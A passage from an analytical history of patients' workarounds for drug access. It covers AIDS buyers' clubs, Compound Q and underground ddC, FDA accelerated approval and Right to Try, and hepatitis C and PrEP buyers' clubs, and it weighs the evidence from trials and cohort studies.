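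Delaney presented the results to about 500 people in September, with efficacy data on 34 of the 51 patients. In nine of 15 patients, the level of p24 antigen, a viral protein doctors used to estimate the amount of active virus, fell by half for two to three months. T4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, had risen by an average of 28% two months after treatment. *Compound Q for AIDS*, a report in the drug industry newsletter Pink Sheet, gives these figures and also lists seven patients with nervous system damage and two deaths. Delaney said the drug was not a cure. Project Inform urged patients not to treat themselves and asked the clubs not to import or distribute the drug.

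### Why the trial could not show a benefit

The trial had no comparison group, so the drug was only one of several possible explanations for the encouraging blood tests. The men had enrolled when other treatments were failing, and measurements taken at a low point often improve by chance. They had also been asked to stop AZT, which can damage the bone marrow where white cells form, so some of the rise in white cell counts may have been recovery from AZT. Fever and inflammation, both common after the infusions, also raise these counts.

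A third of the patients had no efficacy data. If patients who did badly were more likely to be missing from the data, the averages would look too good. Even without this bias, a response in nine of 15 patients is compatible with a true response rate between about 32% and 84%.

The laetrile trial did not need a comparison group because tumors seldom shrink without treatment. Blood markers in AIDS often rise and fall on their own, so an improvement in them is much harder to interpret. Project Inform had stronger evidence of harm than of benefit, because several patients deteriorated soon after an infusion. But AIDS can also cause dementia and fever, so the disease may have caused some of the harm.

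George Annas, a professor of health law at Boston University, objected, as Klugman later did, that nobody can give informed consent to unknown risks. Waites answered that patients were going to inject the drug anyway, and that it was more dangerous to do so unsupervised. This is a good argument for medical supervision, but it does not justify starting at such high doses. The official trial raised its doses gradually so that doctors could spot toxicity before it became severe, although one of its patients had also died by the end of the year.

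Still, Project Inform recorded its patients' results and reported serious side effects within four months of the first infusion, whereas most laetrile use had left no usable records.

In March 1990 FDA gave Project Inform permission to run its own trial, with about 100 patients and a purified version of the drug. Genelabs supplied the drug free, and its partner Sandoz contributed $250,000, according to Pink Sheet's *Genelabs GLQ223 Will Be Used in Community-Based AIDS Trial*. The plan assigned patients at random to an infusion every three weeks or every six. This trial could compare the two schedules, but because everyone received the drug and could continue other AIDS treatments, it still could not show whether either schedule was better than not taking the drug.

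In 1993, researchers reported preliminary results from a better test, which randomly assigned 148 patients who had taken AZT for at least nine months to stay on AZT, switch to purified Compound Q or take both. BioWorld reported that Compound Q alone reduced the amount of virus more than either AZT or the combination, but it did not significantly slow the disease. Project Inform may have been right that the drug lowered p24 antigen but wrong to hope that this would help patients.

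### Underground ddC

Chemists had made ddC in the 1960s, and laboratories could easily buy it for research. The drug company Hoffmann-La Roche was developing it for HIV. According to Pink Sheet, the company's 1990 access program accepted only patients who could not tolerate ddI, a related drug, and for whom AZT had also failed or was intolerable. About 9,000 people had received ddC through official trials and access programs by late 1991. Many others wanted to combine it with AZT, which the access program did not allow.

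Activists asked Roche for wider access to ddC and began making it themselves when Roche refused. By Chan's count, more than 3,000 Americans were taking the underground version by June 1991. That month, researchers presented early results from an official trial of the combination at a conference in Florence, and demand exceeded supply. According to The Pharma Letter's *US FDA BANS COPIED ZALCITABINE* (1992), between 8,000 and 10,000 patients had used underground ddC by February 1992, at a cost of about $50 a month.

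These sales challenged the regulator more than importing European drugs had, because the clubs were now selling a copy of a drug that its developer was still testing. The 1988 import policy also did not cover drugs made in the United States. The sales put research at risk too. John Pottage, a Chicago doctor, told The Seattle Times that some trial participants had their pills analyzed and, if they were on a placebo, bought the drug from a club.

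Suppose a disease worsens in 40% of patients on a placebo and 20% of those on the drug. If 30% of the placebo group secretly take the drug, that group's rate falls to 34% (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20). The apparent benefit shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14, and researchers need about twice as many patients to detect it. Patients who cheat may gain, but future patients wait longer to learn whether the drug works. Roche said its ddC trials were too far along for this to have spoiled them, though it worried about later drugs.

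In early February 1992, the FDA announced that underground ddC varied dangerously in strength. Some capsules contained no drug, which left the patient's virus untreated, and others contained twice the labeled amount, which increased the risk of side effects. Weeks earlier, the San Francisco club had been assuring callers that it tested its supply. It is unclear whether its own capsules were among the faulty ones, but buyers elsewhere had clearly received inadequately checked products.

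Accounts of what FDA did next conflict:

- The agency warned the clubs about the faulty capsules and did not intend to shut them down, according to sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Bootleg AIDS Drug Draws FDA Warning*.
- It told the clubs it had inspected to stop shipping ddC immediately, according to Pink Sheet's *AIDS buyers clubs*. A patient group complained that FDA should also have alerted the other clubs and the public.
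- Investigators had already seized batches from numerous clubs in late January, after a tip from Roche, according to a timeline by the activist organization Treatment Action Group.
- Agents confiscated all the ddC at the Healing Alternatives Foundation on January 24 and threatened further legal action, according to Matthew Purcell, a researcher who studied the club's records and wrote about them for LSE, the London School of Economics.

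These accounts are compatible if FDA acted against the capsules but left the clubs open. At least one confiscation is likely, because Purcell used the club's own papers, but the claim of nationwide seizures depends on the activists' timeline. Chan says underground ddC returned three weeks later from a new manufacturer with tighter quality control. Meanwhile, at FDA's urging, Roche announced a program that let patients take ddC with AZT.

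### Did the clubs help create effective combination therapy?

Effective treatment arrived in 1996, when combinations of antivirals became standard care. Purcell argues that the clubs' search for alternatives to AZT contributed to it. In his account, the San Francisco club supplied ddC for Project Inform's underground trials, the trials showed that ddC worked, and the approvals that followed let scientists test drugs in combination.

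The timing does not support much of this. Researchers were testing AZT with ddC in official trials before FDA approved ddC, and an official trial caused the 1991 rush on the clubs. FDA approved ddC in June 1992 under its new accelerated approval rules while still waiting for Roche's main supporting trial, as Pink Sheet's *ROCHE's HIVID ddC ADDITIONAL DATA* reported. The decisive advance was the protease inhibitors, a new class of drugs developed by companies. Chan describes them as the first HIV drugs that could be said to save lives.

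Chan claims more modestly that club members knew the combination was better than AZT alone before trials proved it. A product manager at Roche's Australian branch told Chan that the underground had taught him more about ddC than his employer had. Chan objected to a large trial called Delta because it gave some patients AZT alone, which he considered inferior treatment.

He was right about the combination, but other patients had been just as hopeful about dextran sulfate and AL-721. Without a comparison group, patients could not reliably tell which hopes were justified, so their experience was a good reason to run a trial quickly but not a substitute for one.

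The clubs' stronger claim is that they gave patients earlier access. Chan calls them "noble failures" because ddC only delayed death, though he believes it kept some people alive until protease inhibitors arrived. That is plausible, but there is no count of those people, and many patients got ddC through official programs. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy*, a later review of patient activism, concludes that early access did not necessarily give patients the best outcomes.

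Hodel had promised to stop selling ddC once patients could get it legally, and underground production ended after the US approval. But some American clubs had considered continuing, because many uninsured patients could not afford Roche's version. Corti, who made the underground drug, wanted to stop. He expected Roche to tolerate copies even less once it had an approved product to sell.

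## 1987 to 2024: regulators open faster routes

While AIDS activists were importing and copying drugs, the FDA was creating legal ways to get some of them. Some of its reforms let patients take a drug before approval, and others made approval faster by accepting earlier evidence or shortening the review.

### Treatment before approval

Rules that took effect in 1987 created the treatment IND (Investigational New Drug), which lets a company supply an investigational drug to seriously ill patients outside its trials once there is evidence that the drug is safe and has some effect. FDA's *International Harmonization Task Force Report Completed* (1992), the first in a file of agency press notes from 1985 to 1995, shows how FDA tried to keep patients enrolling in trials. In 1988 the agency released ganciclovir for an eye infection that blinds people with AIDS. Patients in immediate danger of losing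 their sight could have the drug, but those with milder infections had to join a controlled trial to get it.

Activists wanted access sooner than that. Under the parallel track policy, which the government proposed in 1990 and adopted in 1992, people with HIV who could not join a trial could take a drug while its main trials were still running. The policy was modeled on a 1989 access program for ddI, an antiviral related to AZT. More than 35,000 people had taken ddI through that program when its maker sought approval in 1991, according to *Before the Discovery of HAART*, a history by Harrington, a founder of Treatment Action Group. The buyers' clubs had about 10,000 clients at the time.

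Researchers feared that nobody would join a trial if the drug was available elsewhere, but one federal trial enrolled its patients three months ahead of schedule. It compared ddI with ddC in patients whom AZT had not helped or had made ill, and had enrolled 467 by September 1991. Everyone in the trial received an active drug, so patients gave up little by joining. A trial with a placebo group would have been a harder test of whether patients would enroll.

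FDA now calls all such programs expanded access. They range from a single patient to thousands.

### Approval on a surrogate endpoint

FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) dates the final rule on accelerated approval to December 1992, six months after FDA approved ddC on the same principle. Congress wrote the pathway into statute in 1997. To qualify, a drug must treat a serious disease and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The surrogate endpoint must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, a lower standard than for an established surrogate such as blood pressure. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The drug gets regular approval if the trial succeeds, but if it fails, the company may withdraw the drug, or FDA can do so after a hearing.

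For the early HIV drugs, the surrogate was the number of CD4 cells (also called T4 cells), which HIV destroys, and it was an unreliable guide. In the trial of 467 patients, CD4 counts rose more on ddI than on ddC during the first two months, yet 100 of the 230 patients on ddI died, compared with 87 of the 237 on ddC. The difference in deaths could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the drug that raised CD4 counts more also kept more people alive.

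Harrington sat on the committee that advised FDA on ddC in 1992. He voted for approval because of "the desperate need for new treatments", not because the drug looked effective. The committee had seen a trial in which patients on AZT alone outlived those on ddC alone, so it backed ddC only in combination with AZT. The evidence for the combination was mostly CD4 counts from small studies. A year later, a larger trial found the combination no better than either drug alone in people who had already taken AZT. Many of them probably carried virus resistant to AZT, so the result did not rule out a benefit for patients who had never taken it.

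By 1994 some activists had changed their minds about faster approval. Roche wanted accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor, after testing it in fewer than 1,000 people for less than a year. Treatment Action Group asked FDA to require a trial large and long enough to show whether such drugs worked, and for a while the request made the group the most unpopular in AIDS activism. FDA approved saquinavir in 1995. Harrington reports that the dose was far too low, because only 4% of the drug reached the blood, but still enough to make some patients' virus resistant to other drugs of the same class.

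### User fees and breakthrough designation

In 1992 Congress let FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. FDA used the money to hire reviewers, and in return it accepted deadlines. It now aims to decide on a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, or six if the drug has priority. FDA could already move quickly when it chose to, and had approved AZT in 107 days in 1987. The fees made fast reviews routine, but they did not shorten the trials. Critics object that the agency now depends on money from the companies it regulates.

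Breakthrough therapy designation, which Congress created in 2012, affects how a company tests its drug. A drug for a serious disease qualifies if early clinical results suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. Senior FDA staff then advise the company on how to test the drug efficiently. The company can also submit its application in parts, but the drug must meet the same standard for approval as any other.

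### Zepzelca, from surrogate to withdrawal

Zepzelca (lurbinectedin) went through the whole accelerated approval process in just over six years. The FDA (2020) approved it in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had spread and had grown despite platinum-based chemotherapy. Few treatments existed for these patients. The evidence was a trial in which all 105 participants took the drug. AJMC's *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval to Lurbinectedin in Metastatic Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2020) reported that tumors shrank in 37 of them (35%, confidence interval 26% to 45%).

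As with laetrile, a trial without a comparison group could show whether Zepzelca shrank tumors, but not whether patients lived longer than they would have on another drug. The confirmatory trial, LAGOON, tested this by randomly assigning 724 people to three treatments. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports the results.

| Treatment | Patients | Median survival | Severe side effects from treatment |
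|---|---|---|---|
| Zepzelca alone | 240 | 8.7 months | 35% |
| Zepzelca at a lower dose, with irinotecan | 242 | 10.9 months | 63% |
| Standard chemotherapy (topotecan or irinotecan) | 242 | 10.7 months | 64% |

Neither Zepzelca group outlived the chemotherapy group. Zepzelca alone was much easier to tolerate, so some patients might reasonably have preferred it, but until 2026 nobody could tell them that they might live two months less if they took it. Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026), which sells the drug in the United States, announced the result in June, and FDA withdrew the approval on September 30. Zepzelca is still approved as maintenance treatment alongside an immunotherapy, a use that a separate Phase 3 trial supports.

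### How often early approvals prove right

Most accelerated approvals since 1992 have been for cancer drugs. Researchers count each approved use separately when a drug has several. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers three decades of these approvals. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a more recent group affected patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* describes a smaller group in which every drug had at least five years of follow-up.

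| Approved | Uses | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Shown to help patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2022 (Tibau and colleagues) | 166 | 61% | 18% | 33% of the converted uses lengthened survival |
| 2012–2020 (Naci and colleagues) | 90 | 57% | 18% | 30% of all uses lengthened survival |
| 2013–2017 (AACR) | 46 | 63% | 22% | 43% of all uses showed a clinical benefit |

The 33% in the first row is a share of converted uses only, equal to about 20% of all 166. Across the three cohorts, between 20% and 43% of approvals have good evidence of helping patients, depending partly on what counts as help. The rest did not all fail. In the Medicare study, a third of the uses had no usable survival results, and 27 of the other 57 lengthened life. Survival gains are also hard to detect when patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug after their disease worsens.

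Waiting longer settles few of the open cases. *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined 77 approvals that FDA had converted to regular approval. Confirmatory trials had shown a survival benefit for 25 of them at conversion, and for only seven more after a median of five further years. FDA has also begun to accept weaker confirmation, using one surrogate to confirm another. RAPS, a news service for regulatory specialists, reported that none of the 28 conversions between 2013 and 2020 relied on tumor response rates, but seven of the 19 between 2021 and 2023 did.

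The gains from early access were large but came mostly from a few drugs. Naci and colleagues estimate that about 179,000 Medicare patients took a drug during its early-access period and gained 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months each. Three of the 90 uses, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, account for 68% of those years. Forty-one uses added nothing, and four appear to have shortened lives. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The estimate may be too low because the researchers counted drugs without survival data as giving no benefit. But when records did not show which condition a drug was used for, they assumed its most effective use, which raises the estimate.

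*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) was more favorable, finding that most of the drugs studied did better than existing treatments in everyday practice. Three of the four researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. Outside a randomized trial, doctors may also give new drugs to fitter patients, who would have lived longer anyway.

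Confirmation takes a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8. Many patients with advanced cancer will take the drug and die before anyone knows whether it works. Early approval itself partly causes the delay. FDA's *Project Confirm* explains that patients may not want to risk being put in a control group when they can get the drug from their doctor, so companies often run the confirmatory trial in people at an earlier stage of the disease. *Project Confirm* also acknowledges "dangling" approvals, which stay in force after the confirmatory trial has failed.

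Withdrawals have become more common. In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025) counted 31 withdrawals by August 2024, 24 of them in the previous five years. In nine of the 31 cases, the company had never produced confirmatory data. The odds of withdrawal were about a quarter as high for drugs with breakthrough designation as for those without it, presumably because FDA reserves that status for drugs with striking early results.

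### Aducanumab

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with the disease. The dispute was over whether amyloid reduction, the surrogate, predicted any benefit to patients. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. When the remaining data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. About a third of patients on the high dose had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms.

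In November 2020 FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Of the eleven who voted, ten said no and one was uncertain. FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2021 anyway, using amyloid removal as the surrogate. The committee had not voted on whether amyloid removal could support approval. Three advisers resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, co-authored all three Tibau studies.

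Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. In April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and several private insurers refused to cover the drug. FDA had judged that a benefit was reasonably likely, but Medicare has to decide whether a treatment is "reasonable and necessary", and it found the evidence insufficient. Most patients could therefore legally get the drug but could not afford it. Biogen discontinued it in 2024, before the confirmatory trial had finished.

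FDA's theory had some basis. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial and won regular approval in 2023. But the effect, 0.45 points on the same scale, is small enough that doctors still argue over whether patients notice it. Lecanemab's success also doesn't show that aducanumab worked, because the two drugs bind to different forms of amyloid.

### The 2022 law on confirmatory trials

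In December 2022, Congress responded to the delays by allowing FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before it grants accelerated approval, and by giving it a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. FDA said in draft guidance in January 2025 that it generally intends to require the trial to be underway before approval, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025).

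Some evidence suggests that starting confirmatory trials early helps. In the three-decade cohort, drugs whose confirmatory trial had begun by the time of approval reached regular approval in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. But companies may start sooner when they expect to succeed, so the law may save less time than this gap suggests. Overdue trials were still common in August 2025, when 18 of the 67 US approvals awaiting confirmation in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* had passed their deadlines.

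The law also covers only accelerated approvals, which leaves a large gap. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, describes a study of 385 cancer approvals between 2006 and 2025. In recent years, most of those that relied on a surrogate were regular approvals, which do not require the company to run a confirmatory trial. Over the two decades, the share of approvals based mainly on survival fell from 40% to 19%.

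### Expanded access and Right to Try

The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 let patients get investigational drugs without FDA's permission. By then 41 states had passed similar laws. A patient qualifies if the disease is life-threatening, approved treatments have not worked and no trial is open to them. The drug must have completed Phase 1 and still be in active development. A drug at that stage has about a 14% chance of approval, according to Citeline's figures.

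President Trump has said the law "saved thousands of lives". *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (FactCheck.org, 2026) found no support for this, and it also provides the expanded access figures below. The Right to Try counts come from the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*.

| Route | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded access: single-patient requests allowed | Fiscal years 2010–2015 | 7,110 | 1,185 |
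| Expanded access: single-patient requests allowed | Fiscal years 2019–2023 | 17,806 | 3,561 |
| Right to Try: drugs supplied | May 2018–December 2022 | 12 | About 3 |
| Right to Try: drugs supplied | 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| Right to Try: drugs supplied | 2024 | 5 | 5 |

The two routes are hard to compare. FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) requires companies to tell FDA how many people they treat under Right to Try, but FDA publishes only the number of drugs. Right to Try is very unlikely to have matched expanded access in 2023, because each of that year's four drugs would have had to reach about 890 patients. A year after the law passed, only two patients had publicly said they had used it, according to RAPS's *Right to Try One Year Later*. The expanded access figures are also incomplete because they leave out programs that treat many patients under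 one plan.

The numbers are low mainly because the law removed the need for FDA permission, which FDA rarely refused. FDA allows 99% of single-patient requests. It usually grants emergency requests over the phone, and it took a median of four days to grant the others from 2010 to 2015. The 99% figure leaves out patients whom companies turn away, because a doctor normally secures the company's agreement before applying to FDA. But Right to Try doesn't help those patients either, since neither route obliges a company to supply its drug. "Companies are more likely to say no than the FDA, by far," Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org.

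Companies that do agree have little reason to leave FDA out. They will need its approval later, and it can use confidential data from other trials to correct a risky treatment plan. Many doctors also want FDA to review the plan. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to get a drug through expanded access and 14% through Right to Try.

Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the Cato Institute who supported the Right to Try law, now says it failed, though he credits the campaign for it with making expanded access better known and pushing FDA to simplify the form. The tripling of requests fits his account, but a larger number of promising drugs could also explain it. Researchers have learned little from the patients who used Right to Try. The law limits how FDA may use their results, and FDA lists no drug review in which it used them.

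### Did faster access shrink the workarounds?

Among the AIDS clubs, ddC is the clearest test of these faster routes. In June 1991 FDA allowed a treatment IND for ddC, covering patients whom AZT had failed or harmed. FDA reported that by February 1992 more than 6,000 people were getting the drug this way and more than 3,500 were in trials. Yet the underground market was about as large, partly because the lawful program did not cover taking ddC with AZT. That market ended only after FDA approved the combination in June 1992.

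Easier access may not be the only cause, since approval also made copying legally riskier and the faulty capsules may already have put buyers off. Nobody recorded how many patients switched to Roche's version and how many went without because they could not afford it.

After ddC, the clubs moved on to other unapproved drugs. In September 1995 FDA warned three of them, including the New York and San Francisco clubs, to stop selling thalidomide, the drug whose harms had led to the 1962 amendments. Researchers were testing it for mouth ulcers and severe weight loss in people with AIDS. Patients with either condition could already apply for it lawfully through their doctors, under close monitoring because it can harm a fetus, but some evidently preferred to buy it from a club.

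Patients therefore replaced a workaround with lawful access when it covered the treatment they wanted, on terms they could accept. All of these routes also depend on a company that is developing the drug and willing to provide it, so someone who wants a substance that no company is testing cannot use them.

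## 2014 to 2019: buyers' clubs for hepatitis C and HIV prevention drugs

Faster approval does not help patients who cannot afford the approved drug. From 2014, many people with hepatitis C, a virus that damages the liver and kills about 400,000 people a year, could not afford the new direct-acting antiviral pills. The older treatment took up to 48 weeks, had severe side effects and often failed. *How to set the agenda for hepatitis C* (Kind, Maeschli and Bruggmann, 2022) reports that these pills cured more than 95% of patients in 8 to 12 weeks.

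Gilead Sciences listed a course of sofosbuvir, the leading drug, at $84,000 in the United States. Treating everyone with hepatitis C in the United Kingdom would have cost more than £4 billion even at £20,000 each, according to *Importation of generic hepatitis C therapies* (Ghinea, Lipworth and colleagues, 2016). Many governments therefore rationed the drugs. Douglass and colleagues cite a review of 35 European countries and jurisdictions, in which 46% treated only patients whose livers were already scarred and 17% required patients to stop using illicit drugs. *The Lived Experience of Inequalities in the Provision of Treatment* recounts that British patients who did not meet the criteria were told to wait.

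The same drugs were cheap elsewhere. Gilead had licensed 11 Indian companies to supply more than 100 low- and middle-income countries, and some manufacturers in Egypt and Bangladesh made copies without a license. The prices below come from *Hepatitis C Buyers' Clubs Grow Worldwide As A Way To Obtain Affordable Treatment* (Anderson, 2017) and two conference reports by the news service aidsmap, *Low-cost generic hepatitis C drugs match branded products in viral response* (2016) and *Generic hepatitis C drugs purchased online achieve high cure rates*.

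| Treatment | Price of a course |
|---|---|
| Sofosbuvir, US list price | $84,000 |
| Sofosbuvir with ledipasvir, US list price | $94,500 |
| Generics through an Australian club, early 2016 | $1,400–1,600 |
| Generics through clubs in Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, late 2016 | $700–900 |
| Generic sofosbuvir with daclatasvir, price in India, 2017 | $78 |

Some American insurers negotiated discounts on the list prices, but a patient whose insurer refused to pay could still save tens of thousands of dollars by importing the drug.

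### How FixHepC worked

The Australian club, FixHepC, began when a patient asked James Freeman, a general practitioner in Tasmania, how to import and use the active ingredient from Chinese manufacturers. Freeman had the chemical tested and arranged for it to be made into pills in Australia. Once finished generics became available from India and Bangladesh, the club discouraged Chinese imports because it considered the new supply chain safer.

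The patient was legally the buyer and the club was an agent, because Australian law allows only pharmacists to sell medicines. Australia lets people with a prescription import up to 12 weeks' supply of an unlicensed medicine, which was enough for most patients to complete treatment. Clubs also cite Article 60 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. That article allows governments to exempt small noncommercial consignments from border controls on patented goods, but does not require them to.

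Prescriptions were harder to get in Europe, where doctors may not prescribe an unlicensed medicine just because it is cheaper. FixHepC's British members got around this by consulting an Australian doctor online. Members' own doctors ordered the blood tests, and the club followed the results through a telemedicine service. *High cure rates using generic hepatitis C drugs bought online* (Collins, 2016) reports that laboratories checked the drugs with chromatography and mass spectrometry, which separate and identify a sample's ingredients. The early pills all contained the right drug in the expected amount.

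Ghinea and colleagues estimate that FixHepC helped treat 1,400 Australians before the government began subsidizing the drugs in March 2016. Unlike the AIDS clubs, FixHepC had the support of medical organizations. Australia's professional body for HIV and hepatitis doctors issued guidance on importing generics in October 2015, as Collins reported in *Australian doctors advice for buying generic sofosbuvir for HepC*. By May 2016 most Australians no longer needed the club. That month Australia's drug regulator ordered its website to stop advertising prescription medicines, and the club moved its operations to Myanmar.

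Freeman told Anderson in 2017 that there were around a hundred such clubs worldwide. Importing could be difficult even where it was legal. Italy's health minister confirmed that year that patients could import a drug if the approved version was too expensive or they did not qualify for it, but most Italian doctors still refused to sign the form, said Paolo Corciulo, whose company had taken 200 patients to India for treatment instead. *Access to unauthorized hepatitis C generics* (Garcia, Moore Boffi and colleagues, 2019), a Swiss survey of 781 people, found that only 9% of physicians had heard of a buyers' club and that 36% of all respondents thought imported generics were as good in quality as the brands.

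### What the outcome studies found

Doctors consider hepatitis C cured if a blood test finds no virus 12 weeks after treatment ends. Chronic infection rarely clears on its own, so researchers could tell without a comparison group that the drugs worked, which Project Inform could not do with Compound Q.

Freeman's study, REDEMPTION, followed people who had already decided to import generics. By 2017, 90% of the 448 patients with results had been cured, according to aidsmap's *Generic hepatitis C drugs continue to produce high cure rates*. The cure rate was 91% for genotype 1, the most common strain, and 82% for genotype 3, which is harder to treat. In trials of the same drug combinations, the rates were about 96% and about 90%, respectively.

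Poor-quality drugs probably don't explain this gap, because the club had its products tested. Freeman blamed undertreatment, especially in patients with genotype 3. More than a quarter of the patients had cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver), which nearly doubled the odds of treatment failure. Some of them had taken courses he considered too short. Four patients died, all of liver cancer, one before starting treatment. No unexpected side effects appeared.

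Andrew Hill, a pharmacologist at the University of Liverpool, combined results from several clubs. His group's first analysis covered 568 patients. *95% SVR Rates Using Imported Generic DAAs for Patients With Hepatitis C* (Hill, Khwairakpam and colleagues, 2017) expanded the analysis to 1,150 patients, including those from REDEMPTION. A journal article, *High sustained virological response rates using imported generic direct acting antiviral treatment* (2017), covered 616 patients from three clubs.

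| Cohort | Patients | With a result at 12 weeks | Cured, among those with a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDEMPTION | 448 | All but 2 | 90% |
| Five clubs | 1,150 | 503 | 90% |
| Three clubs | 616 | 250 | 99% |

In the five-club analysis, 95% of patients had no detectable virus four weeks after treatment, and 90% had none at 12 weeks. The title gives the four-week figure.

The highest cure rate comes from the cohort with the largest share of missing results. Many of the patients without a result had probably not yet reached the 12-week test, but others may have stopped reporting because treatment had failed. If 85% of these 366 patients were cured, the cohort's true cure rate would be 91%. The low share of three-club patients with cirrhosis (11%) may also explain part of the difference from REDEMPTION.

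The cure rates also varied by regimen. The FixHepC figures below are an interim count from October 2016, and the others come from the five-club analysis with the REDEMPTION patients removed.

| Regimen | Cured, FixHepC | Cured, other clubs |
|---|---|---|
| Sofosbuvir with ledipasvir | 129 of 148 (87%) | 79 of 79 (100%) |
| Sofosbuvir with daclatasvir | 107 of 132 (81%) | 76 of 79 (96%) |
| Sofosbuvir, with or without ribavirin | 3 of 3 | 21 of 23 (91%) |

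These figures cannot show which regimen is best, because patients' strain and liver damage influenced which one they took. In the other clubs, for example, genotype 3 was far more common among patients on daclatasvir. The FixHepC counts give a cure rate of 84%, but the same report gives an overall rate of 90%, so the club's true cure rate is uncertain by several percentage points.

All these studies depended on results that patients or their doctors sent in from many laboratories. The patients could afford the drugs and manage an online purchase, so they were probably better organized than the average person with hepatitis C. Freeman ran both the club and the study that evaluated it. He told the South China Morning Post, in *A new wave of 'buyers clubs' for cheaper drugs*, that such data give people some faith that importing "isn't an act of complete lunacy", and the data support that modest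 claim well.

The evidence that the generics themselves work is stronger. Perazzo, Castro and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of generic direct-acting agents for the treatment of hepatitis C*, reviewed 19 studies with 57,433 patients. In the four studies that compared generics with brands, the cure rates were practically identical (relative risk 1.00, confidence interval 0.98 to 1.02). They rated seven of the 19 studies as poor, and 95% of the patients came from two large Egyptian studies. Only one of the 19, Hill's three-club cohort, tested whether people could get the same results by ordering the drugs from abroad.

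### Imported HIV prevention pills

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a combination of two HIV drugs that people without the virus take to avoid infection. The United States approved Gilead's version, Truvada, for this purpose in 2012. Britain's health service did not routinely provide it, and private clinics charged about £400 a month, so men began buying generics online for about £40. *DIY HIV prevention* describes two websites, launched by unpaid activists in October 2015, that directed people to relatively reliable sellers. Some clinics gave these buyers HIV tests and monitored their kidneys, and two in London measured drug levels in their blood for free.

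The pills appear to have worked. The South China Morning Post reported on a study of more than 200 gay men in London who had bought generic PrEP through a club. The study found that the pills, mostly made by the Indian company Cipla, were safe and prevented infection. The results may be too favorable, because men who take part in such a study are probably more careful than other buyers.

There was a large gap between wanting to import PrEP and doing it. In Ontario, a men's health group published a guide to ordering generic PrEP online and collecting it in the United States. *The PrEP You Want* (Walmsley, Gallant and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 141 men who had read the guide and questioned 110 of them again three months later.

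| Among the 110 men surveyed twice | First survey | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had discussed PrEP with a health professional | 72 | 88 |
| Had a prescription | 20 | 28 |
| Had ordered the pills | 9 | 6 |
| Had collected them across the border | 1 | 0 |

About 80% of the men said in both surveys that they were likely to import PrEP, but at most one had done so. More than half worried about whether importing was legal, and over a third about whether online sellers were safe. The number who said they had ordered fell between the surveys, so some men probably misunderstood the question or answered inaccurately. Three months was also a short time, and Ontario began partly subsidizing a locally sold generic during the study. But only 11 men said they had decided to get PrEP another way, so most of those who had not imported it had apparently found no substitute.

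Dutch PrEP users behaved much like the patients who had left the AIDS clubs for legal ddC. Most of those interviewed for *Socio-Sexual Experiences and Access to Healthcare Among Informal PrEP Users* switched to local pharmacies after cheap generics arrived in the Netherlands in November 2017. Some kept getting their pills from abroad out of habit or convenience.

New HIV diagnoses among gay and bisexual men at London clinics fell from 1,227 in the year to September 2015 to 915 the following year. In *Fall in new HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men*, Brown, Mohammed and colleagues at Public Health England (2017) mainly credited more frequent testing and faster treatment, which stops people from passing on the virus, rather than imported PrEP. Most of the fall occurred at five clinics that had increased testing by 50% since 2013 and started treatment sooner than other clinics did.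 The fall was also steepest among men who had not been tested in the previous two years. These men were probably not using PrEP, because PrEP users tend to be tested often.

Brown and colleagues calculated that PrEP had directly prevented at most 90 infections in England by the end of 2015, but that estimate leaves out most of the period when the websites were operating. Even if 1,000 men at very high risk had taken PrEP throughout the second year, it would have directly prevented about 90 infections at the 9% annual risk the researchers assumed, while diagnoses in London fell by 312. PrEP could also have prevented further infections that those men might have caused, so it could have made a real contribution to the drop, but it was probably not the main cause.

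Later studies differ on PrEP's role in the fall. *Combination prevention and HIV* lists PrEP as a cause alongside testing and treatment, while *PrEP use and unmet PrEP-need among men who have sex with men* cites modeling that explains the fall without widespread PrEP. None of them separates the effect of imported pills from that of pills men received in trials.

### Did the clubs help governments negotiate?

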